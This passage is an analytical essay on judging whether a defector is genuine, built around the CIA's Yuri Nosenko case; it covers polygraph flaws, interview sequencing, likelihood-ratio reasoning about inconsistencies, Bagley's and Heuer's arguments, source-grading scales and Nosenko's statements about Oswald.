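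Arther had good objections to this test as well. The examiner asked 27 other questions that day before he asked about Oswald. He then asked whether Nosenko had really reviewed Oswald's KGB file, but not whether he had done so before Kennedy's assassination. Nosenko could have truthfully said yes if the KGB had shown him the file afterwards to prepare him for his mission. The second question was whether Oswald had received any KGB "training or assignments", which combined two questions in one.

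Another question had a similar fault, which made it harder to tell a boast from a deception. The examiner asked whether Nosenko had intentionally exaggerated his part in cases "in order to mislead us", and Nosenko said no. He could honestly have given that answer if he had exaggerated to seem important, or if he had not exaggerated at all. The examiner should have asked first whether Nosenko had exaggerated, and then separately why.

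Arther also thought the whole examination was suspect because the examiner had found no deception when Nosenko said there was no possibility of the KGB sending an officer to defect. The intelligence officers the committee interviewed, including KGB defectors, all said the KGB could do this. But a polygraph can at best show what someone believes, and Nosenko may have believed that the KGB would never take such a risk.

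The examiner was not fully independent either. He worked in the same office as Solie, and his report, which went to the chief of Solie's own staff, began by describing Solie's "vast amount of research". The 1968 test was much fairer to Nosenko than the tests of 1964 and 1966, but it adds little to the evidence that he was genuine. The earlier tests add even less to the evidence that he was a plant.

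### The order of a second interview

An officer can combine what worked in the laboratory with the better parts of Solie's method. The order matters because a source who has heard the officer's evidence can no longer give an account uninfluenced by it. The defector who described the engineer's dinner is the example here.

1. **Write down what each explanation predicts.** If the defector was there, he should know things that were not in the report. If he only read about it, he may know the engineer's full name and the date but not what the room looked like. The officer should drop a question if he would expect the same answer from both. He should also note that none of these questions will show whether a plant attended the dinner.

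2. **Let the source talk.** The officer asks for an account of the whole evening and does not interrupt. He tells the source that "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" are acceptable answers. This makes guessing less likely and gives the officer a first account to compare with the evidence.

3. **Ask about things he is unlikely to have rehearsed.** Where did the engineer sit? Who arrived last? The officer should choose details that a guest would probably have noticed, and ask similar questions about another dinner from the same period that nobody doubts.

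4. **Change the form of the question.** On another day, the officer asks for a sketch of the table instead of repeating his questions. A mismatch is a reason to look more closely, not proof of a lie, since a truthful man may also have forgotten who sat where.

5. **Ask about the evidence before revealing it.** Perhaps the officer has a hotel record that places the defector in another city that night. He first asks where the defector slept and how he got home. He then says he has information about the defector's travel, and only later shows him the record. If he starts with the record, an embellisher can simply say that he caught a late train.

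6. **Discuss the contradiction without threatening him.** The officer reads out both statements and asks how they fit together. He also asks how the source knows each part. The defector may say that he read the report and wanted to sound important. The officer should make that admission easy, because he can still use what the defector learned from the report.

7. **Give the result to someone else.** A colleague who has not formed a view of the source should read the transcript and check the new details. If an important point is still in doubt, another interviewer can ask about it in a different way. A polygraph, if the service insists on one, should come after this work and cover a few clear questions, each about one thing. The officer should not use it as a threat, or tell the source he has failed when he has not.

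## Weighing inconsistencies as evidence that a source is a plant

Some of a source's statements may still conflict after a careful second interview, and the officer has to decide how much more suspicious this should make him. Nosenko's critics had a very long list of discrepancies and argued that so many could not be chance. Whether they were right depends on how often a genuine defector's file would contain similar discrepancies.

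### What one contradiction is worth

A contradiction is evidence that a source is a plant only if plants contradict themselves more often than genuine defectors do. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the evidence if the source is a plant by its probability if he is genuine. A ratio above 1 should make the officer more suspicious, a ratio below 1 should make him less suspicious, and a ratio of 1 should leave his opinion unchanged.

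Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of defectors are plants, and that after months of questioning 90% of plants and 80% of genuine defectors have contradicted themselves at least once. Out of 1,000 defectors, 90 of the 100 plants and 720 of the 900 genuine defectors will have done so. Of the 810 defectors who contradict themselves, 90 are therefore plants, so finding a contradiction raises the chance that a defector is a plant from 10% to about 11%.

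The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.80, or 1.125. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.125 to 9, which is again about 11%. To get from 10% to 50%, the officer would need evidence with a ratio of 9, and to get to 90%, a ratio of 81. If nine plants in ten did something, a ratio of 81 would mean that only about one genuine defector in 90 did it.

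Nobody has counted how often real plants contradict themselves, and there may be too few known plants for a count to help. Genuine defectors must contradict themselves often, since honest people's accounts change. In experiments, liars were about as consistent over repeated interviews as truth-tellers. If trained agents are similar, an ordinary contradiction is about as likely from a plant as from a genuine defector, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 whatever the exact percentages.

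### Why people overrate inconsistency

Police officers, prosecutors and judges told Strömwall and Granhag that truthful people are more consistent than liars, which is a common belief. In *Police Officers' Perceptions of Statement Inconsistency*, Deeb, Vrij and colleagues asked 71 experienced interviewers in Australia, Canada and Britain which verbal cues they used to detect lies. Without prompting, 46% named inconsistency, and only the amount of detail came up more often. In earlier surveys, which gave respondents a list of cues, up to 87% of officers agreed that inconsistency was a sign of deception.

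The officers looked for contradictions more than for omissions, reminiscences or repetitions. Experiments give more support to their view that the most useful comparison is between a statement and other evidence. Officers who had spent more years interviewing were less inclined to see repetition as a sign of truth. The correlation was modest (−0.31), and a survey cannot show that experience caused the difference, but the result is encouraging.

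People probably make this mistake because they consider only how a liar would behave. A plant will probably contradict himself eventually, so a contradiction seems to fit the theory that the source is one. The officer also has to ask how often a genuine source would do the same, which is harder to imagine when he is looking for a spy.

People also disagree about whether a contradiction exists, like the observers who split almost evenly over whether one suspect's story had changed. Hudson and colleagues had 285 people read the pairs of statements from the team's interviews. The readers tended to believe the pairs they thought were consistent, but they judged honesty correctly only 51% of the time. Their ratings of how much each speaker had repeated, omitted or contradicted did not match trained coders' counts.

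The readers' overall impressions of consistency did predict which statements were honest, although their ratings of contradictions and omissions did not. Perhaps they noticed something useful that the coders were not counting. But the experiment used only 16 pairs of statements, so a few unusual speakers could have had a large effect on the result. A colleague's remark that a source "is inconsistent" is not evidence until the debriefer has seen the two statements.

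### When weak evidence adds up

Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case. Suppose an officer finds ten discrepancies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they are independent, he can multiply the ratios to get a combined ratio of about 58. If he initially put the chance that the source is a plant at 10%, it rises to about 86%. Dismissing each discrepancy because it is weak on its own would therefore be a serious mistake.

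Discrepancies are independent only if, among genuine defectors, those with one discrepancy are no more likely than the rest to have the others, and the same holds among plants. Discrepancies in a debriefing file often aren't independent. If a transcriber misheard a man's account of his career, that one error may produce a false school, an impossible graduation date and a "changed" story about his first job, which an officer could mistakenly count as three separate pieces of evidence.

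The table shows how much this matters for the ten discrepancies. The figures are again only illustrative.

| How the ten discrepancies arose | Pieces of evidence to count | Chance that the source is a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Each separately | 10 | 86% |
| Six from one cause, the other four separately | 5 | 46% |
| All from one cause | 1 | 14% |
| All from a transcript that the tape shows to be wrong | 0 | 10% |

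The last two rows differ because an officer who suspects a common cause may not yet know what it is. The inconsistencies are still some evidence against the source if the cause might be a badly learned legend, but they stop being evidence once the tape shows that the source never made the statements.

The result is also very sensitive to the ratio. If each of ten independent discrepancies has a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.5, the chance rises only to about 22%. No officer can reliably tell a ratio of 1.1 from one of 1.5 by judgement, so the final percentage deserves little trust. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions the officer is relying on.

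### Bagley's 835 pages

Bagley's *The Case of Yuriy Ivanovich NOSENKO* (1967), an 835-page study that officers called the "thousand-page paper", compared Nosenko's account of his schooling, family life, promotions and operations with what other sources had reported. Bagley based his argument on the total number of anomalies, which he thought was far too great to be chance.

Heuer called this way of judging a source the anomalies approach, one of the five paths in his article's title. The analyst looks for conflicts within a source's story or between the story and outside information, and treats any he cannot explain as a sign of hostile control. This is a natural way to begin, since an officer has to notice a problem before he can investigate it. But the approach depends on knowing how many anomalies a genuine case would contain.

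Bagley told the House committee that a small fraction of the anomalies in Nosenko's case would have caused "the gravest doubts" about any other defector. Comparing Nosenko with other defectors is right, but the number of anomalies also depends on how hard people look for them. If 2% of a genuine source's statements conflict with other information, an officer who checks 500 statements will find about ten anomalies, and one who checks 20,000 will find about 400. Farndon described about two weeks of counterintelligence questioning for most genuine defectors, while interrogators questioned Nosenko on 292 days. A fair comparison would use the proportion of checked statements that produced anomalies and include defectors whom the agency already trusted.

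The CIA also had no standard for deciding how many anomalies were too many. Its reinvestigators found that it had no explicit written criteria for judging a Soviet defector's bona fides. Bagley often wrote about a technique he called "mirror reading", but the reinvestigators could not find a definition of it in the thousands of pages he and his staff left behind.

In six pages near the end of his study, Bagley considered innocent explanations, including faulty memory, selective memory, embellishment, a combination of these, and insanity. All of these explanations place the fault in Nosenko, but some of the anomalies came from the people questioning him.

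Heuer responded to the long list of anomalies by looking for errors that could have produced them even if the defector was genuine. The case records show at least six sources of error, each of which could produce many anomalies at once. The last column matters because an explanation that could account for any anomaly does not help show whether the defector is genuine.

| Source of error | Anomalies it could produce | What it could not explain |
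|---|---|---|
| Faulty records of the meetings | False claims, and "changes" when he repeated what he had really said | A contradiction that is audible on the tapes |
| Wrong ideas about the KGB | Apparent ignorance of things a man in his job should know | Ignorance of work he said he had done himself |
| Boasts and self-protective lies | A false rank or date, and other false details to match it | A falsehood that did him no good |
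| Poor memory and drink | Wrong dates, and details from one case attached to another | Statements he later said he had known were false |
| Pressure during confinement | Guesses, retractions and new guesses | Anything he said before April 1964 |
| Mistakes by other informants | Repeated conflicts with the same person's account | Conflicts with several people who had no contact with each other |

An officer can use the table to group the anomalies before weighing them. Twenty failures to describe a deputy chief's duties may all result from one mistaken job description. The entry date that Nosenko admitted making up belongs in a separate group.

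Heuer, like Bagley, had a personal stake in the dispute. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared in 1975 that his position in the Nosenko affair would probably prevent him from advancing further in operations. That stake is a reason to test his argument as carefully as Bagley's, though not to reject it.

### Whether a real legend would have been tidier

Heuer argued that some of the anomalies counted in Nosenko's favour. Nosenko gave three dates for joining the KGB, and Heuer thought a service preparing a legend would have given him one. He thought it would also have told Nosenko about operations already known to the CIA, because revealing them would not have harmed the KGB and would have made him look well informed.

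In terms of likelihood ratios, Heuer was saying that these faults were less common among plants than among genuine defectors. This is reasonable for the dates. One of the first things anyone would ask a defector is when he joined his service, so a plant's instructors would surely make him learn the date.

A defender could use this argument to excuse anything. If Nosenko had given the same date every time, his supporters could have said that he was consistent because he was telling the truth. But shifting dates and a steady date cannot both be evidence of honesty. Before the officer hears the answer, his estimate of the probability that the source is a plant must equal the average of the estimates he would reach after each possible answer, weighted by how likely he thinks each answer is. If shifting dates would make him less suspicious, a steady date must make him more suspicious, at least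 slightly.

The two changes in suspicion need not be the same size. Suppose that 5% of plants and 10% of genuine defectors give shifting dates. An officer who starts with a 10% probability that a source is a plant should lower it to about 5% if the dates shift, but raise it only to about 10.5% if they stay the same, because nearly everybody gives steady dates. Heuer's argument is therefore coherent if he accepts that steady dates should make an officer very slightly more suspicious. A defender who counts both steady and shifting dates in the source's favour makes the suspicion impossible to confirm.

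How much the argument helps Nosenko depends on how well plants follow their instructions. Bagley accepted that Nosenko might have forgotten parts of a learned story, or embellished it and then forgotten what he had added. If plants often do this, they may give shifting dates nearly as often as genuine defectors, and the ratio will be close to 1. The three dates show that Nosenko lied about when he joined, but they are much weaker evidence for or against the KGB having sent him.

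Heuer's point about known operations is better, but it may support the view that Nosenko was a genuine KGB officer who exaggerated his job, rather than the deputy chief he claimed to be. A real deputy chief of the embassy section should have known about major operations against the embassy, and a well-briefed plant should have known about those the CIA had already discovered. A genuine officer who exaggerated his job might not have known about either, so if Nosenko was ignorant of such operations, this favours that explanation over the other two. Bagley's study had a section on operations against the embassy that Golitsyn had reported and Nosenko had not. An officer could go through these one by one, but would have to ask in each case whether the KGB knew that the CIA knew. The KGB could assume so if it had approached an American who was likely to report the approach to his embassy, but often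 it would have had to guess.

Nosenko's critics had made the opposite mistake by counting confirmation against him. In 1964 he urged the CIA to recruit two of his old friends, Vladimir Suslov, a senior official at the United Nations in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, a Soviet diplomat in Paris. The agency had independent reports that both men might be open to recruitment, which would normally make a source more credible. But in a July 1964 memorandum, the Soviet division wrote that the independent reports about Suslov supported its suspicion that the KGB was offering him to the Americans.

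The CIA's reinvestigators thought this reasoning destroyed the basis for confirming information, because every other source might be part of the same deception. They were right about the logic. A hostile service can arrange for two agents to support each other, and an officer should consider that possibility. But if he expects a plant's reports to be confirmed, he has to treat unconfirmed reports as slightly better evidence than confirmed ones that the source is genuine. Few officers would accept that, and those who won't should not count confirmation against the source either.

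### Bagley's reply

Hart's testimony in September 1978 made Bagley look foolish and cruel, and Bagley replied the next month in a letter to the committee's chief counsel. Bagley (1978) wrote that he could still remember at least twenty clear cases in which Nosenko had lied about KGB activity or his own career. Bagley also remembered a dozen cases in which Nosenko was ignorant of matters he claimed to have been responsible for, and Bagley saw no innocent explanation for them.

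In his testimony that November, Bagley complained that the CIA had taken the doubts one by one, each out of context, and found an excuse for each. This is a serious objection, because if each of twenty independent anomalies has an 80% chance of being innocent, the chance that all twenty are innocent is about 1%. Someone who looks at them separately will find a plausible excuse every time and never notice how unlikely it is that all the excuses are true.

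Bagley also showed that some of the usual excuses for Nosenko did not fit the facts. Nosenko had no alcohol in detention, so drink could not explain his answers there. Mistreatment could not explain his story about Oswald, because he told it to the CIA and the FBI before anyone mistreated him, and to the committee long afterwards. These are the right kind of objections because they test whether an alleged cause was present when Nosenko made the statement.

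Even if all twenty falsehoods were lies, that would not show that any of them served the KGB. A single habit of boasting could have produced many of them. Bagley's argument is strongest where personal motives and memory cannot easily explain the anomaly, and he rightly gave more weight to evidence from outside Nosenko's own story.

#### Six explanations of the Oswald story

Nosenko insisted that the KGB had never questioned Oswald, a former US Marine who wanted to live in the Soviet Union. The committee found his account contradictory, and Hart himself called it implausible. Bagley went through six possible explanations:

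1. The KGB had kept Nosenko from knowing everything. Bagley rejected this because Nosenko said he had personally taken part in the decisions and reviewed the file.
2. Nosenko had a bad memory. Bagley replied that he had changed details but never the main point.
3. He was boasting, and perhaps repeating something he had overheard. Bagley thought he would have taken this back in detention.
4. He had invented the story to calm American fears. Bagley rejected this on the same ground.
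5. The story was true. Bagley contrasted it with the treatment of a Finnish couple who had crossed the Soviet border in 1953 and asked for citizenship. The KGB questioned them for eleven months and then sent them to a camp. Oswald had also told the American consul in Moscow that he had offered the Soviets information about radar, but Nosenko said the KGB never learned that he had military information to offer.
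6. The story was a message from the Soviet leadership that the KGB had nothing to do with Kennedy's assassin. Only this explanation was left.

Ruling out alternatives in this way works only if the list is complete and every rejection is sound. Bagley rejected the first explanation because Nosenko insisted that he would have known, but elsewhere Bagley doubted Nosenko's claims about his own importance. A genuine officer could have read an incomplete file, exaggerated how much he had learned from it, and sincerely concluded that nobody had spoken to Oswald. Bagley did not test this possibility, which combines parts of the first and third explanations.

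The sixth explanation also fits almost anything Nosenko might have said. Bagley attributed the unchanging core of the story to KGB discipline, and the changing details to forgetting and embellishment. In his letter he agreed that Nosenko had "recited" the same story in each session with the committee. He also thought the story seemed learned when the details did not match and Nosenko said he could not remember his earlier answers. If both sameness and change are signs of a learned story, neither helps much in recognising one. Honest people's accounts usually have a steady core and shifting details too.

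Bagley also had an argument that did not depend on Nosenko's manner. The KGB had many thousands of officers, and the CIA was in secret contact with only one of them, Nosenko. Yet Nosenko had been involved with Oswald's case when Oswald arrived in the Soviet Union in 1959, when Oswald asked for a visa in Mexico in 1963, and when the KGB reviewed Oswald's file after the assassination. Bagley called the CIA "unbelievably lucky," meaning that he did not believe it was luck.

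This is one striking coincidence rather than three. If Nosenko was a senior officer in the department that dealt with American tourists, his job could explain why he handled Oswald's case in 1959, and his knowledge of the case could explain why his superiors consulted him later. It was still surprising that the CIA's one source had that job, so the coincidence should count against him somewhat. According to Bagley, a Soviet embassy attaché told Epstein, who wrote *Legend*, that Nosenko knew more about Oswald's time in Russia than anyone else. A Soviet official would be unlikely to vouch for a traitor, so this fits Bagley's theory better than Nosenko's account.

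#### Evidence from outside Nosenko's story

Bagley said he became suspicious of Nosenko in 1962, when he compared Nosenko's reports with information Golitsyn had given six months earlier, and he denied that Golitsyn's theories had started his suspicions. The two men's information overlapped on at least a dozen points, including a specific lead to a spy inside the CIA, and Nosenko's versions tended to make Golitsyn's leads look harmless or direct them elsewhere. This pattern matched a purpose of deception listed in a secret KGB document of the period: "to negate and discredit authentic information which the enemy has obtained".

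Some overlap is expected between two officers of the same service. But if Nosenko's versions were false in ways that would have protected real spies, the likelihood ratio could be very high, and neither drinking nor vanity would explain the pattern. If Golitsyn had misunderstood some of his leads, a genuine defector might have corrected them in the same way. An officer would have to find out who was right about each lead before counting it as evidence.

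Hart had cited two of Nosenko's reports as proof of good faith, one about the microphones in the American embassy in Moscow and one that led to the arrest of a Soviet spy in a Western European government. Bagley answered that Golitsyn had already given approximate locations for some of the microphones. Golitsyn had also known of the spy's reports, though not his name, and the KGB had cut off contact with the man when Golitsyn defected. Nosenko's information only helped the West catch him sooner.

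If Bagley was right, the KGB lost much less from these disclosures than Hart had suggested. The disclosures are then weaker evidence that Nosenko was genuine, but they are not evidence against him, because a genuine defector would have made them too. Their likelihood ratio moves from well below 1 to near 1.

More damagingly, Nosenko had said there were no microphones in the new wing of the embassy, and had carefully explained why. According to Epstein, whom Bagley cited, searchers later found 134 there. A false assurance of that kind could have protected a working KGB operation, so it has a much higher likelihood ratio than a wrong date or an invented medal. Still, a genuine officer might not have known about another department's installation, or might have repeated what colleagues told him. Bagley sensibly suggested that the committee check the number with the State Department. It would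 also have been worth asking when the KGB installed the microphones.

Bagley and Hart also disagreed about what Golitsyn had said about Nosenko's career. Hart told the committee that Golitsyn had confirmed Nosenko's KGB positions. Bagley said that Golitsyn had visited the embassy section in 1960 or 1961, when Nosenko claimed to be its deputy chief, and knew that Nosenko was not working there. Golitsyn could have confirmed one post and denied another. The record of Golitsyn's own words, with the date he said them, would be better evidence than either man's summary.

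### Fourteen anomalies and a split vote

Three officers reviewed the anomalies, kept 14 as important, and split two to one in favour of Nosenko being genuine. Reviewers can therefore agree on which anomalies deserve attention and still disagree about the source. The vote does not mean there was a two-thirds chance that Nosenko was genuine.

If all 14 were independent and each had a ratio of 1.5, they would raise a 10% suspicion to about 97%. Someone who accepted the 14 and still thought Nosenko genuine would need to believe that they were weaker than this, that several had the same cause, that there was strong evidence that he was genuine, or that far fewer than 10% of such sources were plants.

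The CIA's reinvestigators relied partly on the rarity of plants. They called the chance that the KGB would attempt such an operation, or succeed in it, "negligible" from the outset, because there was no record of the Soviet Union using an acknowledged Soviet citizen to infiltrate a major non-communist government. If only one defector in 1,000 was a plant, the same 14 anomalies would raise the chance of a plant to just 23%.

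But their reason for so low a figure is weak. A record of known cases leaves out any plant who was never caught, and a false defector can do harm by misleading a government without ever working inside it. Bagley said the KGB had been sending false defectors to the West for sixty years, but this doesn't give a percentage either, because he did not say how many genuine defectors came over in that time. Both sides needed a count of past cases, and without one the result could depend largely on the starting figure they chose.

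Some evidence in Nosenko's favour did not depend on his word. The CIA's *Yuriy Ivanovich NOSENKO* includes a translated entry from a top-secret 1969 Soviet book of wanted people. The entry describes him as a former employee of the state security organs and records that a military court sentenced him to death in his absence on 23 July 1964. After the first hostile interrogation, Bagley had begun to think that Nosenko might never have been a real KGB officer, and the entry is hard to reconcile with this.

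The entry is less decisive against the theory that Nosenko was a real officer on a mission. The KGB might have had him condemned to protect his cover, and kept the truth from the people who compiled the book. If every genuine defector and half of all plants would appear in such a book, the entry has a likelihood ratio of one half. If each of the 14 anomalies has a ratio of 1.5, the entry would cancel more than one of them but fewer than two.

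## Deciding what to believe, claim by claim

When Hart testified to the House Select Committee on Assassinations in 1978, Congressman Christopher Dodd asked him why anyone should believe Nosenko. Hart said that the important things Nosenko had reported had mostly proved accurate. Dodd took this to mean that a man who was credible on some subjects was credible on all of them. Hart disagreed and said he was asking the committee to believe only that Nosenko had spoken about Oswald in good faith, not that what he said was true.

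Dodd and Hart were discussing three separate questions:

- Is the source under hostile control?
- Is he generally truthful?
- Is this particular statement true?

Whether one of a source's claims is true is some evidence about the others, but it doesn't settle them. Even a plant has to tell the truth most of the time for people to believe him when it matters.

An officer does not always need to answer all three questions. When Nosenko said there were microphones in the American embassy in Moscow, technicians could open the walls and look, regardless of who had sent him. Nobody could check in the same way whether the KGB had ever spoken to Oswald. For a claim like that, the officer must rely much more on his opinion of the source, so misjudging the source does the most harm there.

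### One grade for the source and one for the information

Many services grade the source and the information separately. British naval intelligence developed the usual system, often called the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. A report graded B3 comes from a usually reliable source (B) and is possibly true (3).

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
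| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true, and the number on how likely this report is, given everything else the grader knows. A newly arrived defector has no earlier reports, so he should get an F. If he describes something the service has no other information about, his statement gets a 6.

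Neither scale has a grade for hostile control. A planted source whose service gives him true reports to pass on can be graded B as easily as an honest source, so an officer has to record any suspicion of control somewhere else.

Graders are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, but they often seem to choose them together. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an earlier US Army field exercise in which 87% of the grades were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is reasonable, because a source who has usually been right will probably be right again. But if nearly three-quarters of reports have the same grade, the grades do little to help a reader choose between them.

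Samet also tested 37 army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. About a quarter treated the two grades as independent, while the rest expected a reliable source's report to have a high accuracy grade too. Each captain was fairly consistent about the probabilities he attached to the grades, but the captains differed widely, so one officer's "probably true" could mean something quite different to another. Samet had excluded another 12 officers for giving incoherent answers, so the full group probably did worse.

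People who read the grades can also confuse the source with the information. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to judge information from its grades alone. The analysts thought information graded E1 was slightly more likely to be accurate than information graded A5, which makes sense because other sources had confirmed the E1 information. But they rated the A5 information as more trustworthy, even though the question wasn't about the source. An officer who wants a colleague's opinion of a statement should therefore ask whether it is true rather than whether it is trustworthy.

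Samet asked what a grader should do when a few sources give the same highly improbable report. For example, a grader could have given Nosenko's invented story of a recall telegram a 1, the top grade for information, because Fedora seemed to confirm it. A grader should give a 1 only if he has good reason to think the sources are independent.

Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that a report is true. This would be easier to use, but a reader could not tell how much of the probability came from the source's reputation. If the source later turned out to be a plant, nobody would know which reports to downgrade. It seems better to keep both grades and add a note saying how the source claims to know the information.

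### Solie's rule about admitted lies

Solie had to decide whether Nosenko was under hostile control. In his October 1968 report, he wrote that no accurate standard existed for identifying a dispatched KGB officer, and he called his own list of questions arbitrary. He would judge Nosenko mainly on whether Nosenko had defected voluntarily and without the KGB's knowledge, and whether the KGB had known about his earlier meetings with the CIA. Nosenko's admitted lies and exaggerations would not "per se" show that he was a false defector.

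The critics' final study had seven main conclusions. Six were that Nosenko had not joined, served or been promoted as he claimed, and the seventh was that he could not be certain the KGB had recruited nobody at the American embassy. All seven could be true of a genuine defector who had lied about his career. Under Solie's rule, the critics therefore needed further evidence that the KGB had sent him.

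Solie asked eight questions instead:

1. Is Nosenko the person he claims to be?
2. Is his claimed KGB career plausible?
3. Has he given an acceptable explanation for contacting the CIA in 1962 and defecting in 1964?
4. Does his information fit the career he claims?
5. Did his information seriously damage the KGB or significantly benefit Western intelligence?
6. Does it contain signs of deception, or of secrets the KGB gave away deliberately, that would show the KGB sent him?
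7. Is there evidence of any objective that could justify the KGB in sending him with no specific mission and permission to speak freely?
8. Is there evidence that the KGB knew about his meetings with the CIA before he defected, or ever briefed him on how to behave?

Solie's rule is sound if "per se" means that lies alone are not enough to establish hostile control. Lies should still count, because some are much better evidence of hostile control than others.

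The eight questions are also mostly about Nosenko and his information as a whole. Solie could answer every one in Nosenko's favour without establishing whether a particular statement was true, and none of them mentions Oswald.

### What Nosenko said about Oswald

Nosenko's account was surprising from the start. He said that when Oswald asked to stay in the Soviet Union in 1959, the KGB turned him down as uninteresting without speaking to him. After Oswald cut his wrist, Nosenko said, the Soviet government let him stay because his suicide might damage relations with the United States, but the KGB still did not question him.

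The House Select Committee on Assassinations' *Oswald in the Soviet Union* (1979) reproduces part of Nosenko's questioning in June 1978. He knew of three Americans who had asked to defect between 1955 and 1960, and Oswald was the only one the KGB had rejected as uninteresting. Oswald had been a radar operator at a base used by U-2 spy planes. Nosenko agreed that the KGB would have been very interested in someone with that background, but said it did not know this about Oswald and had not asked him.

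Nosenko had also said that his department was too busy with an American exhibition in Moscow. Kenneth Klein, a lawyer for the committee, pointed out that the exhibition had closed on 4 September, six weeks before Oswald arrived. Nosenko replied that the Americans who worked there had stayed on for quite a long time and that the KGB was still watching them.

Klein then compared the 1978 account with what Nosenko had said in 1964:

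| Subject | What he said in 1964 | What he said in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching Oswald in Minsk | To the FBI: only checks at work, inquiries among neighbours and associates, and a review of his mail. To the CIA: no physical or technical surveillance | Physical surveillance for a month or more at a time, and telephone tapping |
| Oswald's KGB file | He had "thoroughly reviewed" it | It had seven or eight thick volumes, and he could not read them all |
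| Oswald's mental health | The KGB made no psychological assessment, but the hospital thought he was not quite normal | Two psychiatrists found him unstable, and Nosenko read their reports |
| Oswald's visa request in Mexico City | He did not know how the embassy had informed Moscow | He had read the embassy's cable |

Nosenko said that his English had been poor in 1964, that his interrogators had drugged him and kept him awake, and that he did not trust their records. These are reasonable objections to the CIA interview of 3 July 1964, when he was already in confinement. They don't explain his answers to the FBI, whose report is dated 5 March, a month before his confinement began. Nosenko said he might have forgotten to mention the surveillance to the FBI, or the agents might have left it out. He also said that a new defector needs time to settle down.

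Those explanations are possible, but the committee could not check them against a recording. Nosenko remembered the FBI taping the conversations, but the committee's staff found only the agents' written statements. The FBI told the committee that between 1964 and 1968 it took no position on whether he was telling the truth, but accepted his statements "at face value". Grading the statements 6, meaning that their truth could not be judged, would have been clearer.

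In its *Final Report* (1979), the House Select Committee on Assassinations was certain that Nosenko had lied about Oswald, either to the FBI and CIA in 1964, to the committee in 1978, or both times. The committee did not decide whether he had lied for the KGB. Despite its low opinion of his account, it believed that the Soviet government was not involved in Kennedy's assassination.

"Certain" seems too strong if it rests only on these contradictions. They show that some of his statements were false, but not that he knew it. After fourteen years he could have sincerely remembered reading a cable that a colleague had only told him about. The contradiction about the psychiatrists' reports is harder to explain this way, because when the CIA asked him in July 1964 whether the hospital had done any psychological testing, he said that he did not think so and that there had been no such report.

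Hart's practical advice was close to the committee's conclusion. He found Nosenko's account of Oswald "incredible" and said he would disregard it, because nobody could confirm it independently and it seemed doubtful in itself. He still thought Nosenko believed it. But Hart had chosen not to investigate the Oswald part of the case because he could not get full access to the FBI's files, so his confidence in Nosenko's good faith about Oswald came mostly from his opinion of Nosenko on other subjects.

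### Ignorance, boasting or deception

Nosenko may have been right that nobody in the KGB spoke to Oswald. If he was wrong, the main explanations are that he did not know, that he was boasting about how much he knew, or that the KGB had told him what to say. Each explanation leads an officer to expect something different.

| Explanation | What an officer would expect | Evidence that fits | Evidence that does not fit |
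|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | He is right about his own work, and admits that others may have known more | He said he had not read the whole file | He would not admit to Hart that he might not have known everything |
| Boasting | He gives himself a larger part than he had, and is weak on papers he claims to have read | He first said he had heard about the visa request, and later that he had read the cable | By 1978 he claimed to have read less of the file than in 1964 |
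| Deception | He never gives up the point that matters to the KGB, and other Soviet evidence supports him | He always said the KGB had not spoken to Oswald | A Soviet hospital record contradicted him about Oswald's mental health |

Hart supported the first explanation with a story about himself. He had once run the CIA's Cuban task force, and when somebody asked him whether there had been an attempt to assassinate Fidel Castro, he said in good faith that he didn't think so. His colleagues had kept it from him. A KGB officer could easily have been in the same position. The story shows that this kind of ignorance is possible, but not that anyone hid an interview with Oswald from Nosenko.

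The Soviet government had given the hospital record to the Warren Commission, which investigated Kennedy's assassination in 1964. According to the record, Oswald's mind was clear and he had no psychiatric symptoms. When Klein showed Nosenko the record, Nosenko said it had never been in the KGB's file and that the KGB had sent the Americans a false document.

This disagreement is some evidence against deception, but not strong evidence. If the KGB had written Nosenko's story, it would probably have made sure that the documents Moscow released supported him, though different offices may have failed to coordinate. Nosenko's claim of forgery is weaker still without independent support, since he could say the same of any Soviet document that contradicted him.

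Nosenko's refusal to change the main point of his story does not settle whether it is true. Better evidence would come from someone who had worked on Oswald's case in Moscow or Minsk, or from the original file. If either showed that the KGB had questioned Oswald, an officer would still need to know whether Nosenko had seen the pages that proved it.

Bagley did not test the possibility that Nosenko's account mixed ignorance with boasting. This explanation fits most of the evidence if Nosenko was also too proud to admit to Hart that he could have missed something. It calls for caution, though, because it can account for any awkward fact in more than one way.

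### When every discrepancy gets an excuse

Hart told the committee that he saw no reason to think Nosenko had ever told an untruth, except when he had forgotten, did not know, or was exaggerating under the influence of alcohol. That cannot be right, because these innocent explanations were so broad that they covered lies Nosenko himself had admitted, such as the one about the telegram.

The officers Hart criticised had made the opposite mistake when they treated confirmation of Nosenko's claims as evidence against him. New evidence had little chance of changing anyone's mind, because the officers could always find a reason for suspicion and Hart could always find an excuse.

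Solie's report is open to a similar criticism. In three of his eight questions, he asked whether there was evidence of KGB deception, a KGB objective or KGB knowledge of the meetings. A competent service would try to leave no such evidence, so finding none supports Nosenko only to the extent that Solie could have expected to find some if Nosenko was a plant. The seventh question is also rather narrow. The KGB might have sent a man with a specific mission, such as reassuring the Americans about Oswald, and let him speak freely about other things to make him believable.

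MuckRock's *CIA abandoned logic to clear Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko* goes much further, arguing that every criterion in the 1968 report now points towards Nosenko being a plant. According to the article, the CIA reasoned that the KGB would send a false defector to disown Oswald only if it had not been behind the shooting. Even if that is right, it does not clear Nosenko, because the KGB may well have been uninvolved and still have wanted to convince the Americans of this. This objection removes one reason for thinking Nosenko genuine, but it does not show that the KGB sent him.

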